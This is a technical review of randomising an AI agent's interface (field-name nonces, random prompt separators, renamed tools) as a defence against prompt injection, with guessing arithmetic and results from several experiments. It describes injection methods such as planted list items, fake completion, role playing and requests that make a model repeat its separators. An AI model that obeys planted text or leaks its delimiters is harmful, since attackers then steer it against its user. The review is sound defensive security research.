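# Randomising an AI agent's interface as a defence against prompt injection and reconnaissance

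## What is randomised, and against whom

In moving target defence, the defender keeps changing parts of a computer system, at random or over time, so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes useless. Most computers already use one form of it. When a program starts, the operating system loads its parts at random places in memory, so an attacker who has worked out the addresses on one machine can't rely on them on the next. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. Its interface is everything it sees and acts through: the structure of the prompt, the names and descriptions of tools, field names, identifiers and files. Randomising the interface means giving some of these a form the attacker can't predict.

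The published experiments suggest that randomisation usually stops attacks that have to reproduce a hidden value, but does little against attacks that work through the meaning of text, because changing names doesn't change that meaning.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, added a nonce, a random string generated afresh for one request or session, to each field name in the data an agent reads. They then ran 108 attacks that tried to pass off an outsider's text as trustworthy data. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, fell from 49.1% (53 attacks) to 28.7% (31 attacks). Attacks that needed the agent to mistake planted text for a particular field failed because the attacker couldn't reproduce the nonce. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that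 the agent was processing as a whole, such as an invented transaction in a history it had to add up. The agent counted the false item even though it had the wrong nonce. Benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes correctly when nobody attacks, fell from 86.5% to 83.3%.

### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether the landlord has replied about the lease. The program around the model keeps a running text, the context, which opens with the developer's instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The program adds the user's question and sends the whole text to the model. The model answers with a tool call, such as get_emails with the landlord's name as the search term. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies to the user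 instead of calling another tool. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the same loop into six steps, two of which (fetching background material from a database and reasoning out a plan before acting) are optional.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs it expects. The model reads these along with the rest of its context and chooses which tool to call, such as get_emails, rather than following a hard-coded rule.

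A call to get_emails returns a list of objects, one per message, with fields such as email_id, sender, subject and body. Choi and colleagues point out that these fields deserve different amounts of trust. The mail service supplies the field names, the identifier and the sender's address, but whoever wrote the email supplies the subject and body and can put anything in them. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question. Only separators, which are markers around untrusted text that show where it begins and ends, distinguish it from the rest.

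That arrangement makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which text planted in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, makes it act against its user's intent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. The applicant never accesses the recruiter's system. In the attacks that Choi and colleagues built, the planted text imitates data instead of giving orders. It might look like a second email from a trusted sender, for instance, and the agent continues the user's task with false facts.

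David C's larger point is that a database can enforce a boundary between commands and data, so that no input runs as a command, but a language model has no such boundary inside it. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and may therefore ignore a random marker in a prompt. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) describes an older scheme that scrambles a program's machine instructions with a secret key. Code injected without the key decodes into nonsense that the processor can't run, so the defence doesn't depend on any judgement about the code.

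Ordinary code looks up some parts of an agent's interface, so those parts behave like that processor. Others depend on the model detecting that something is wrong. The parts of the email assistant's interface that a defender could randomise divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the interface | Fixed form | Randomised form | What a wrong value leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | The same label around every email | A new random string for each request | The model may or may not notice |
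| Field name | sender | sender plus a nonce | The model may or may not notice |
| Message identifier | 1, 2, 3 and so on | Random strings | The program finds no such message |
| Tool name | send_email | An arbitrary name that the program maps back to the real one | The tool call fails |
| File layout and file type | Attachments in one known folder, with familiar extensions | Folders and extensions that vary | The file doesn't open |

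There is some published work on each row. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) randomises the separators. It argues that agents assemble their prompts in fixed patterns, which lets attackers infer the structure and write text to fit it. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) includes a defence that disguises tool names and the names inside each tool's code, to counter attacks that rename tools.

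A failed lookup is the stronger protection against an attacker who has to supply the identifier. But if planted text gets the model to send an email, the lookup won't fail, because the model can look up the tool's current name and will use it correctly.

### What moves, how and when

The term "moving target defence" comes from network security, but the idea is older. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces it to fault-tolerance research in the 1970s and dates the present field to a US federal research programme that took it up in 2009. The approach assumes that nobody can build a perfectly secure system, so it aims to make attacks harder. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *moving target defense*, says it increases attackers' uncertainty, shortens their window of opportunity and makes probing take more effort.

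*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes any moving target defence as a triple, ⟨M, T, C⟩. C is the set of configurations the system can switch between, T is a timing function that determines when it switches, and M is the movement strategy, a function M: H → C that takes the history H of past configurations and returns the next one. M has to involve chance, because an attacker who watches a predictable rotation for long enough will learn it.

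In the email assistant with nonces on its field names, C is the set of all possible suffixes, M draws one at random regardless of history, and T fires at the start of each request. The same triple also fits a computer network. In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) built a test network in which C is the set of routes traffic can take between machines, and T fires at a fixed interval, for example every 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

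Cho and colleagues sort the "how" into shuffling (rearranging or randomising settings), diversity (swapping in different components that do the same job) and redundancy (keeping several copies). Interface randomisation for agents is nearly all shuffling. Cho and colleagues sort the "when" into changes on a timer, changes triggered by an event such as an intrusion alarm, and mixtures of the two.

A defence can be strong in one part of the triple and weak in another, so it helps to consider the parts separately. For example, the operating system chooses random memory addresses when a program loads and doesn't change them afterwards, so any addresses leaked while the program is running stay correct until it stops. A larger C wouldn't help there. A nonce that the email assistant's developer generated once, at installation, would have the same weakness.

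Three other defences are easily confused with this one. The first is secrecy of design, which fails permanently once somebody works the design out. Attackers can usually work out an agent's design, and Choi and colleagues list the ways: reading the source code of an open agent, running a closed one on their own machine, or intercepting its traffic. (If the format exists only on a remote server, the attacker has to coax the model into revealing it, which doesn't always succeed.) They therefore assume an attacker who knows the data format, and keep only the nonce secret. Farhad and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who knows that the network has moving defences but doesn't know its present state, though their attacker also starts without a map of the network or the schedule of changes.

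Decoys, which are false files, credentials or machines planted to mislead or reveal an intruder, are harder to separate from moving target defence. Cho and colleagues say that deception gives the attacker false information, while moving target defence changes what is true about the system. Moving the folder that holds the user's contracts is therefore moving target defence, and adding a second folder of fake contracts is a decoy. But earlier surveys classed decoys as moving target defence, and deception researchers class moving target defence as deception. Cho and colleagues count decoys as moving target defence only when they change the attack surface, the parts of the system an attacker can engage with, as when the defender deploys different decoys at different times.

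Access control determines what a caller may do, regardless of what the tools are called. An email assistant whose sending tool has an unguessable name can still send the lease to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol's guidance makes the same distinction for handles, the strings a server issues to refer to things such as a shopping basket: "a handle is a name, not a capability". The server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. The exception is a server that doesn't authenticate its callers. It can rely only on the handle, which therefore becomes the credential, and the guidance then calls for enough randomness and a limited lifetime. David C also emphasises access control for agents, and recommends a rule under which a model processing someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have.

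### Planted text and exploring attackers

Papers on this subject describe two quite different contests in much the same words.

In the planted-text case, an attacker writes an email that the user's own assistant reads. The attacker can't see the system prompt, the tool list or the nonce for this request, and may never find out what the assistant did. The assistant sees all of these, as it must to do its job, so the attacker doesn't need to guess anything the assistant can be left to fill in. The defender also has to avoid confusing the assistant, because its mistakes harm the user.

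In the exploring case, the model belongs to the attacker. It may have got into the company's mail server and be listing folders, opening files and reading error messages. This is reconnaissance, which means finding out what a system contains and how it is arranged. Sengupta and colleagues place it at the start of the standard model of an intrusion and add that patient intruders repeat it each time they reach a new machine. The attacker's model sees the current random names whenever it looks, so randomisation can help only if the names change before the model uses them, or if the odd names cause it to make mistakes.

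A model may be easier to throw off than a conventional scanning tool. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers language models that break into systems as a test, notes that such agents rely heavily on the text they observe, so a defender can redirect them by putting misleading content in their way. That is closer to deception than to movement, and it leaves open how much random but truthful names would help. Sengupta and colleagues distinguish between an exploration surface and an attack surface. Moving the exploration surface makes the attacker's map wrong, while moving the attack surface makes the attack itself inapplicable, as when an exploit for Linux arrives at a machine that now runs Windows. Renaming a file moves only the exploration surface, so an intruder who finds the file again can read it as well as before.

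Results from one case don't carry over to the other. A suffix on the sender field may defeat an outsider who has to write the email without seeing the suffix, but it gives no protection from an intruder who can print the field names.

### The argument as four premises

The case for randomising an agent's interface rests on these claims:

1. The attack depends on some detail of the interface.
2. The attacker cannot predict that detail.
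3. The attacker cannot learn it in time to use it.
4. Legitimate work still succeeds.

The first three have a close precedent in coverage, unpredictability and timeliness, the conditions that Hobson and colleagues set for older moving target defences. They write S for the part of the system that stays still and D for the part that moves. Coverage requires that I(D; S) = 0 and ¬expl(S), meaning that the still part reveals no information about the moving part and isn't enough for an attack on its own. They treat coverage as all or nothing, because if only a tenth of a company's data matters, a defence that protects 80% of the data may miss that tenth, just as one that protects 50% may.

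Premise 1, the claim that the still part isn't enough for an attack, is unusually hard to satisfy with agents. If a defender renames every tool and field in the email assistant, the assistant will still understand a request to forward the lease, because it has to understand requests to do its job. The meaning of text is therefore part of S, and changing D doesn't stop an attack that needs only that meaning, however large D is or however fast it changes.

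For premise 2, Hobson and colleagues require that the moving part have high entropy, H(D) ≫ 0, meaning that the attacker faces too many possibilities to guess among. The odds of a correct guess depend on the length of the random value and the number of tries. They also caution that unpredictability depends on the movement staying secret, because an attacker who finds out the current value doesn't have to guess, however many possibilities there are.

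Timeliness, the counterpart of premise 3, covers that gap. Let t₀ be the time of the attacker's last look at the system and T the time the attack then takes. Hobson and colleagues require I(D at t₀ + T; D at τ) = 0 for every moment τ up to t₀, so that nothing the attacker saw earlier gives any information about the system at the moment of attack. Frequent changes don't guarantee this. Changing the system every minute is too slow if the attacker needs ten seconds, and the defender often can't tell when the attacker is looking. Hobson and colleagues call poor timeliness the greatest flaw they found in existing techniques. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* argues that the benefit of changing a system before an attacker can finish an exploit is often much smaller than one would expect.

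Checking any of these conditions requires specifying the attacker. Against planted text, the defence depends mostly on premises 1 and 2, because the outsider rarely sees the interface. Against an attacker who explores the interface, it depends mostly on premise 3. It also matters whether the attack is fixed in advance or "adaptive". That word can mean either that the attacker knows the defence or that the attacker revises the attack after each try, as the automated searches in *PIPETTE* (2026) do.

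Premise 4 is about the drawbacks of randomisation. Cho and colleagues warn that frequent changes interrupt service in ordinary networks, and an agent's model must also work with names nobody would choose. The Model Context Protocol's draft specification forbids a server to vary its set of tools from one connection to the next. It also recommends listing them in the same order each time, partly because models run more cheaply when the start of the prompt repeats exactly and the system can reuse earlier computation. But the rule applies to the server, and the program on the user's side may already add prefixes to tool names when two servers offer tools with the same name. A defender could therefore do the renaming there, although the system would reuse less computation whenever the names changed.

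## How much protection an unpredictable value gives

Premise 2 is that the attacker cannot predict the detail an attack depends on. Security researchers have tested that claim on ordinary programs for more than twenty years, mainly with two defences. One randomises where a program sits in memory, and the other randomises the language in which a computer accepts commands. Attackers could guess short hidden values within minutes. Long values were hard to guess, but programs sometimes leaked them.

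### Random addresses and secret encodings

Most operating systems now use address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which loads programs at random memory addresses, to protect against attacks that exploit memory errors. Suppose a web server sets aside 64 bytes for some input and doesn't check the input's length. Longer input spills into neighbouring memory, where the server keeps the address of the code it will run next. An attacker can overwrite that address with the address of a useful function already in memory, such as one that runs system commands. With ASLR, the function's address on another copy of the server is the wrong address on this one, so an attacker who uses it will probably just crash the server.

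The first implementation came from PaX, a set of security patches for Linux. PaX splits a program's memory into three areas: the program's own code, the shared libraries and other mapped memory, and the stack, which holds working data for the functions now running. When the program starts, PaX shifts each area by its own random offset. On the 32-bit Intel processors of the time, these offsets had 16, 16 and 24 bits of randomness. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a 16-bit offset has 65,536 possible values.

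Instruction set randomisation defends against attackers who inject their own code by scrambling a program's instructions with a secret key. In *Countering Code-Injection Attacks With Instruction-Set Randomization*, Kc, Keromytis and Prevelakis (2003) proposed that the processor unscramble each instruction just before running it. No common processor could do this, so they tested the idea in a software emulator, which was much slower. They thought a 32-bit key was long enough, because an attacker can try keys against a live server far more slowly than a codebreaker can try them on a captured message.

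*SQLrand* (Boyd and Keromytis, 2004) applied the idea to databases. A website often builds a database query by taking a template written in SQL, the standard query language, and inserting whatever a visitor typed. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types SQL, and the database runs it. SQLrand appends a secret number to every SQL keyword in the developer's templates, so with the key 123, "select" becomes "select123". A proxy between the website and the database checks for the number, removes it and passes the query on. Keywords typed by a visitor lack the number, so the proxy can't parse the query and rejects it. In tests, this blocked known attacks on two web applications, phpBB and PHP-Nuke, and added at most about 6.5 milliseconds to a query. The nonces that Choi and colleagues added to an agent's field names work in much the same way, except that a language model, rather than a proxy,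 reads them.

### The arithmetic of guessing

If the secret is equally likely to take any of n values, a single guess is right with probability 1/n. The average number of guesses an attacker needs depends on whether the value stays the same between guesses. Shacham, Page and colleagues worked out both cases in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004).

If the value is fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The chance of succeeding on exactly the t-th guess is the chance that the first t − 1 guesses fail, times the chance that the next one is right:

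(n−1)/n × (n−2)/(n−1) × … × (n−t+1)/(n−t+2) × 1/(n−t+1) = 1/n

Everything else cancels, so success is equally likely on any guess from the first to the n-th. The average number of guesses needed is therefore (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2, or about half of n.

If the defender redraws the value after every guess, the attacker can't rule out values that have already failed, because any of them may be right next time. With n possible values, each guess has a 1/n chance of being right, so the attacker needs n guesses on average.

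A 16-bit value has n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, so one guess has a 0.0015% chance of being right. The attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average against a fixed value and 65,536 against one that changes after every guess. Changing the value more often than that adds nothing, so redrawing can at best double the work. Making the secret one bit longer also doubles it.

The PaX design document gives the chance of success within x guesses as x/n for a fixed value and 1 − (1 − 1/n)ˣ for a redrawn one. For 16 bits, that comes to:

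| Guesses made | Chance of success, fixed value | Chance of success, value redrawn each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% | 0.0015% |
| 16,384 | 25% | 22% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 262,144 | 100% | 98% |

An attacker facing a redrawn value can never be certain of finishing, but that is little comfort at 98%.

### Guessing in practice

Shacham and colleagues tried this on an Apache web server running on 32-bit Linux with the PaX protection, after adding a memory error modelled on a real one. Older attacks of this kind needed a stack address as well as a library address, which could mean guessing 40 bits at once. Shacham and colleagues instead used an address that the server had left on the stack, so they had to guess only the 16-bit library offset. Apache handles its visitors with copies of one parent process. When a wrong guess crashed a copy, the parent started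 another with the same layout, so the offset stayed the same from one guess to the next. Over ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

That is about 150 guesses a second. Brad, a contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave, objected that the speed depended on Apache accepting 150 connections at once, which other services wouldn't do. The test was reasonable for Apache, since 150 was its default setting, but Brad is right that the 216 seconds depend on the server as well as on the randomisation. At one guess a second, the same attack would take about nine hours.

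Defenders can also limit the number of guesses, because a wrong guess usually crashes something. The PaX document recommends adding a program that detects crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. An administrator would still be diagnosing the problem when the attack finished, and a server that shut itself down after a crash would let anyone who could crash it take the site offline. Attackers could also spread their guesses over thousands of hijacked machines, or stay just below the crash rate that triggers a reaction. Even so, a threshold can slow an attacker considerably. If the program reacted at ten crashes a minute, an attacker making nine guesses a minute would need about two and a half days on average.

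They expected 64-bit processors to solve the problem, since these would probably leave at least 40 bits for randomisation, but actual systems use fewer. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured Linux, Windows 11 and macOS and found no part of a program's memory with more than 32 bits of randomness. On Linux, the position of the standard C library, a favourite target, had 28.8 bits until a performance change in kernel version 5.18 reduced it to 19. The paper then tested an attack that had to guess this position. Over 500 runs, it needed 555,765 guesses on average and took just under 33 minutes. The layout changed with every guess, so the formula gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 guesses, within about 6% of the result. With the earlier 28.8 bits, guessing at the same rate would take about 19 days.

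An attacker can sometimes improve the odds by making many values work. If w of the n possible values work, a single guess succeeds with probability w/n. *The Illusion of Randomness* describes an attack on Linux that needed to find a piece of text in a region with 24.5 bits of randomness, or about 24 million possible positions. Filling six megabytes of memory with copies of the text raised the chance of a hit to 1 in 4,096. At the 300 guesses a second the paper assumes, 4,096 guesses take about 14 seconds.

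Agents have an advantage here because a nonce is text and can be as long as the developer likes. Suppose an email assistant used 16-bit nonces and an attacker sent planted emails to a million of its users. About 15 of the emails would contain the right nonce by luck. With 32-bit nonces, which fit into eight hexadecimal characters, the chance that any of them would is about 1 in 4,300. As long as only an exact match works, developers can make a correct guess extremely unlikely by adding a few characters.

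### What redrawing the value adds

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight sorted attacks on randomised programs into five classes and examined how much repeatedly changing the secret helps against each.

| Attack | How it gets past the secret | What changing the secret adds |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a route that doesn't involve the secret | Nothing |
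| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the secret on the attacker's behalf | Nothing |
| Guessing | Tries values until one works | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Finds out the value, then attacks | May stop the attack if changes are very frequent |
| Incremental | Learns the value piece by piece | Possibly a great deal |

Circumvention largely ended interest in instruction set randomisation. According to *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption*, the technique lost its appeal as other protections made injected code less useful and attackers turned to reusing code already in the program. That code is correctly encoded, so attackers don't need the key. Against an agent, planted text that works through its meaning is a circumvention attack, and a model that looks up a renamed tool for an attacker is a deputy.

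Redrawing the random value helps most against incremental attacks. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values. But if the server's behaviour reveals when a single byte is right, the attacker can solve the bytes one at a time, with at most 256 tries for each and 1,024 in all. Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005) used this approach against instruction set randomisation in *Where's the FEEB?* and could learn enough of the key to infect a server in about six minutes.

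When the key changes, the attacker loses any partial progress. Evans and colleagues modelled the four-byte case with a new key after every m tries, so the attacker has to find all four bytes within one interval. For m = 100, the chance of doing so in any one interval is about 1 in 1,100, and the attacker needs about 250,000 tries to have a 90% chance of success. That takes 14 minutes at 300 tries a second, so Evans and colleagues consider changes at this rate ineffective. For m = 4, the attacker has to guess every byte correctly the first time, which takes about 17 billion tries on average, or nearly two years at the same speed. Changing the key every four network messages would put a heavy load on most servers, though Evans and colleagues cite a system that changed its instruction key every tenth of a second and ran about 14% slower.

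An outsider who plants text in an email usually gets no such feedback. An attacker who can query an agent repeatedly and read its replies might get it. In that case, a fresh nonce for each request would give more protection than the doubling in the guessing formula implies.

### Disclosure

The PaX document acknowledges that randomisation gives no protection against an attacker who can observe the random bits, and programs leak such values in several ways. For example, a function may copy text without marking where it ends, so when the program prints the text, it also prints whatever comes next in memory, which may include a randomised address.

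One address can reveal many others. PaX moves each memory area as a block, so Shacham and colleagues could work out the position of every function in the library once they had found one. *The Illusion of Randomness* found a weaker form of the same problem between areas. On Linux, the main program and its heap, the memory it requests while running, each had about 28.8 bits of randomness, but the distance between them had only 13. Someone who learns an address in the heap therefore has about 8,000 positions to try for the program instead of hundreds of millions. Windows and macOS choose library positions only when the computer starts, so an attacker who can run any program on the machine can learn where the libraries are in other programs too.

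SQLrand's key leaked in one of its own tests. Boyd and Keromytis used a 32-byte key, which nobody could guess. The proxy stopped the injected query as intended, but phpBB by default showed visitors the failed SQL query whenever it got no results back, and the query contained the key. They had designed the proxy to keep the key out of the database's error messages, but this didn't cover queries that phpBB itself displayed. They concluded that the method still depends on good coding practice elsewhere.

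A language model can also leak the current nonces, because they are in its prompt and it can repeat them. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) points out that random delimiters don't prevent this if the model treats a request to reformat or encode its instructions as a legitimate task.

Redrawing the value helps against leaks because it limits how long a leaked value stays useful. Shacham and colleagues note this benefit, though they found almost none against guessing. However, the value has to change after the leak and before the attack. Evans and colleagues estimate that gap at two network round trips, because attackers can automate everything in between. Few servers can change their memory layout that quickly. According to the PaX document, moving a program while it runs isn't feasible, because some of the information needed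 to correct its internal references no longer exists.

An agent's developer has an easier task, because the program around the model writes a new prompt for each request and can include new nonces each time. A leaked nonce then works only until that request ends. An attacker could still use it during a long task in which the agent reads the attacker's material several times.

Despite these failures, specialists in a survey described by Cho and colleagues rated address space and instruction set randomisation best for cost and effectiveness among 39 moving target techniques. The survey reached 120 experts and judged effectiveness only by how much work a technique makes for the attacker.

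### Exact machines and interpreting models

The arithmetic assumes that a wrong value fails. Kc and colleagues state that the security of their scheme depends on wrongly encoded code causing an error. They accept that some injected code might still work after decoding, but consider this about as likely as a random number generator producing a working attack. SQLrand's proxy is stricter still, because it recognises a keyword only if it carries the right number. In the formula w/n, w is 1 or close to it, unless the attacker manages to increase it. The same holds for the parts of an agent's interface that ordinary code looks up, such as message identifiers.

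Field names and separators are different, because the model interprets them. A planted line might label its sender field with the wrong suffix, omit the suffix, or state in a sentence who the message is from. A processor would reject all three, but the model might accept any of them, just as agents in Choi and colleagues' tests accepted list items with the wrong nonce. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

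So for these parts of the interface, the length of a nonce doesn't determine how much protection it gives. If the model ignores the suffix, all n values work, so w equals n and the attacker's chance of getting past the nonce is 100%, whether it has 16 bits or 256. w has to be measured experimentally for a particular model and prompt.

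## Random markers around untrusted text

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* proposes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), a scheme for randomising separators, and gives a formula for how often an attack will succeed. Results from PPA and a later version that makes a new separator for every request suggest that a separator's appearance and the wording around it matter much more than whether an attacker can predict it.

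### How the scheme works

PPA keeps a list of separators. Each is a pair of strings, one for the start of the untrusted text and one for the end. For every request, the program around the model takes three steps:

1. It draws one pair at random from the list.
2. It wraps the untrusted text in that pair.
3. It names the pair in the system prompt, which tells the model that the input lies between those two strings and that it should ignore any instructions there.

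The program can also pick the system prompt's wording at random from a second list. It then joins the pieces and sends them to the model.

Suppose an email assistant always wraps emails in curly brackets. An attacker who knows this can put a closing bracket in the middle of an email, so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted part. Under PPA, the attacker may know the method and even the full list of marker pairs, but doesn't know which pair the program drew this time. In the paper's experiments, the hostile text is in the user's own input rather than a third party's email, but the wrapping works the same way.

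### The breach formula

An attack on PPA can succeed in two ways. The attacker may guess the separator correctly, or the model may obey the planted instruction anyway. Let n be the number of separators in the list, Pᵢ the chance that an attack gets past separator i without a correct guess, and P̄ the average of Pᵢ over the list. The chance of a breach is then

P = 1/n + (n − 1)/n × P̄

The paper assumes, without testing it, that a correct guess always succeeds. For an attacker without the list, the paper drops the 1/n, which leaves roughly P̄.

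The paper works through two examples. With 100 separators and a P̄ of 5%, the chance of a breach is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, or 5.95%. With 1,000 separators and a P̄ of 1%, it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%. The second example changes both numbers, and the lower P̄ accounts for most of the drop. Lengthening the list to 1,000 while leaving P̄ at 5% only lowers the chance to 5.1%, whereas keeping 100 separators and reducing P̄ to 1% lowers it to 2.0%.

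With P̄ fixed at 5%, the two terms compare as follows:

| Separators in the list | Breach by a correct guess | Breach without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 84 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 4.95% | 5.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The two terms are equal when n = 1 + 1/P̄, which is 21 separators for a P̄ of 5%. With more separators than that, most breaches don't involve a correct guess. The formula also equals P̄ + (1 − P̄)/n, so the total never falls below P̄, however long the list is.

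### What lowers the second term

The researchers therefore searched for separators with a low Pᵢ. They wrote 100 by hand, including single brackets, rows of symbols, labelled markers and emoji, and tested each against variants of 20 strong attacks. They kept the 20 separators that let through fewer than 20% of the attacks. A language model wrote variations on these, and repeated rounds of testing and rewriting produced 84 separators. Each let through at most 10% of the attacks, and the average was 5% or less.

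Separators of ten or more characters worked better than short ones, and explicit labels such as BEGIN also helped. Emoji separators never brought the attack success rate below 10%, probably because the model treated them as decoration. None of the helpful features requires randomness, so a developer could build them all into a single fixed separator.

The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. The team tried five versions on GPT-3.5 with the same list of separators, so the attacker's chance of guessing the separator stayed the same, but attack success ranged from 21% to 95%. The best version stated where the user's input was and told the model to ignore instructions in it. The worst called the marked area the "valid input zone" and warned only about external commands, which a model could easily take as permission to follow commands inside the zone.

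Randomising the wording also has a drawback. On these figures, a program that picked among the five versions with equal probability would let through about 47% of the attacks, more than twice as many as one that always used the best version. The team used only the best version in the main experiment.

That experiment used 1,200 attack texts, at least 100 for each of 12 known methods, against an agent whose task was to summarise its input. The team ran every text five times on each of four models, for a total of 6,000 attempts per model. Another language model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

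| Model | Attack success, all methods | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | Fake completion, 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | Fake completion, 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3% | Role playing, 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | Role playing, 33.4% |

Fake completion and role playing don't need to imitate a separator. In fake completion, the attacker writes as if the model had already finished the user's task. In role playing, the attacker persuades the model to adopt a persona that has no rules.

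All four models are now well behind current ones, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The main experiment had no run without PPA and none with one good fixed separator, so its results can't be used to work out how much of the protection came from drawing separators at random. With the same wording and the same model, 21% of attacks succeeded in the wording test and under 2% in the main experiment. The wording test used fewer attacks and the main experiment used only the best separators, so either difference could explain the gap.

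### A fresh separator for each request

PPA's list of separators is public because it is part of the open-source code. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, were also concerned that a separator that leaks in one reply stays on the list and will be used again. Their version makes a new pair of markers for every request. The program combines the time in nanoseconds, a session identifier and a 16-byte nonce, and runs them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. It keeps the first 24 characters, adds the label BEGIN and puts equals signs at both ends. It makes the closing marker the same way with the label END. Each marker has 2⁹⁶ possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing it.

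According to PPA's formula, this should make little difference. With 84 separators, the 1/n term is 1.2%, even if the attacker has the whole list. An attacker who makes one guess per request gains no more than that from a leaked separator, because the program has only a 1 in 84 chance of drawing it again. Removing the term would lower attack success by about one percentage point.

Dorzhiev and Liu measured much larger falls. They attacked both versions, using the same style of system prompt, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. One attack, called M1, disguises its instructions with altered spelling and adds urgency.

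| Attack | Model | Runs per version | Success, separator from list | Success, fresh separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 88% | 38% |
| M1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 45% | 38% |
| M2, an attempt to override the task by changing its context | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 9% | 0% |
| Instructions split into pieces | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 87% | 13% |
| Several methods combined | Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 40% | 20% |

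For M1 on Llama, the 95% confidence intervals are 80–93% and 29–48%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the intervals are 36–55% and 29–48%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. For the attacks with 30 runs, Dorzhiev and Liu give a margin of about 9 percentage points, but their formula gives about 17. The fall from 40% to 20% could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 87% to 13% is too large for that.

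They also checked how often a separator appeared in the model's reply. An attack that planted false boundary markers in the text got the model to reveal separators from the list in 14 of 30 runs and fresh ones in none, although it never achieved its main goal against either version. Another attack was a request to repeat the separators, which worked every time against both versions. A leaked fresh separator is no use to an attacker in later requests.

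Ordinary code can catch some of these leaks. PPA's PyPI page, *llm agent protector*, describes a function that searches each reply for the current separator, and Dorzhiev and Liu recommend filtering replies for any text that looks like a separator. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It tested nine set-ups against an attacker that learned from its failures, and the only one that never leaked a secret used code to check replies before the user saw them.

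### What caused the fall

Leaks can't explain why M1's success on Llama fell from 88% to 38%. Dorzhiev and Liu saw no leaks in any run of that attack, and they had written all the attacks in advance, so none could have used a leaked marker. Guessing can't explain the drop either, because a 1 in 84 chance of a correct guess is too small to account for a 50-percentage-point difference.

The most likely explanation is the form of the markers, although neither paper tests this. The example separator on the software page is a row of equals and plus signs, identical at the start and the end. The new markers contain the words BEGIN and END, so the model can tell which is which. Labels and length had already helped in PPA's own search. Some separators on the list have labels too, so Dorzhiev and Liu in effect compared a mixed collection with a set in which every marker is long and labelled. The random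 characters may also help by standing out from ordinary text, but a fixed string of random-looking characters would stand out just as well.

An easy test would be to make one marker in the new form, keep it for every request and run M1 against it 100 times. If success stayed near 38%, changing the marker between requests would have contributed nothing against M1. If it rose back towards 88%, the inference would be wrong.

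Both versions seem to do little harm to ordinary work. Dorzhiev and Liu had a language model score the answers to 100 harmless requests from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.96 with no defence, 4.98 with the list and 5.00 with fresh separators. But the test could hardly have detected an improvement because the scores were so close to the maximum, and it would have missed any harm that appears only in harder tasks.

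Peng Liu of Pennsylvania State University co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. No outside group seems to have published a test of either version.

### Random delimiters in other experiments

Other researchers have compared random separators with two other kinds. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested all three on GPT-4, using one fixed attack and every pairing of seven user tasks with seven attacker tasks. It scored how well the model carried out the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. Averaged over the 49 pairings, the score was 0.75 with no defence, 0.66 with XML tags (labels in angle brackets), 0.64 with random sequences and 0.48 with three quotation marks. When the user's task was to summarise a text, as in PPA's experiments, random sequences scored 0.75, the same as no defence.

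The attack didn't try to close or copy the separator, so making the separator unpredictable couldn't help. But the test shows that random characters alone don't make a marker effective. The quotation marks also lowered GPT-4's score for correcting grammar from 0.48 to zero when there was no attack.

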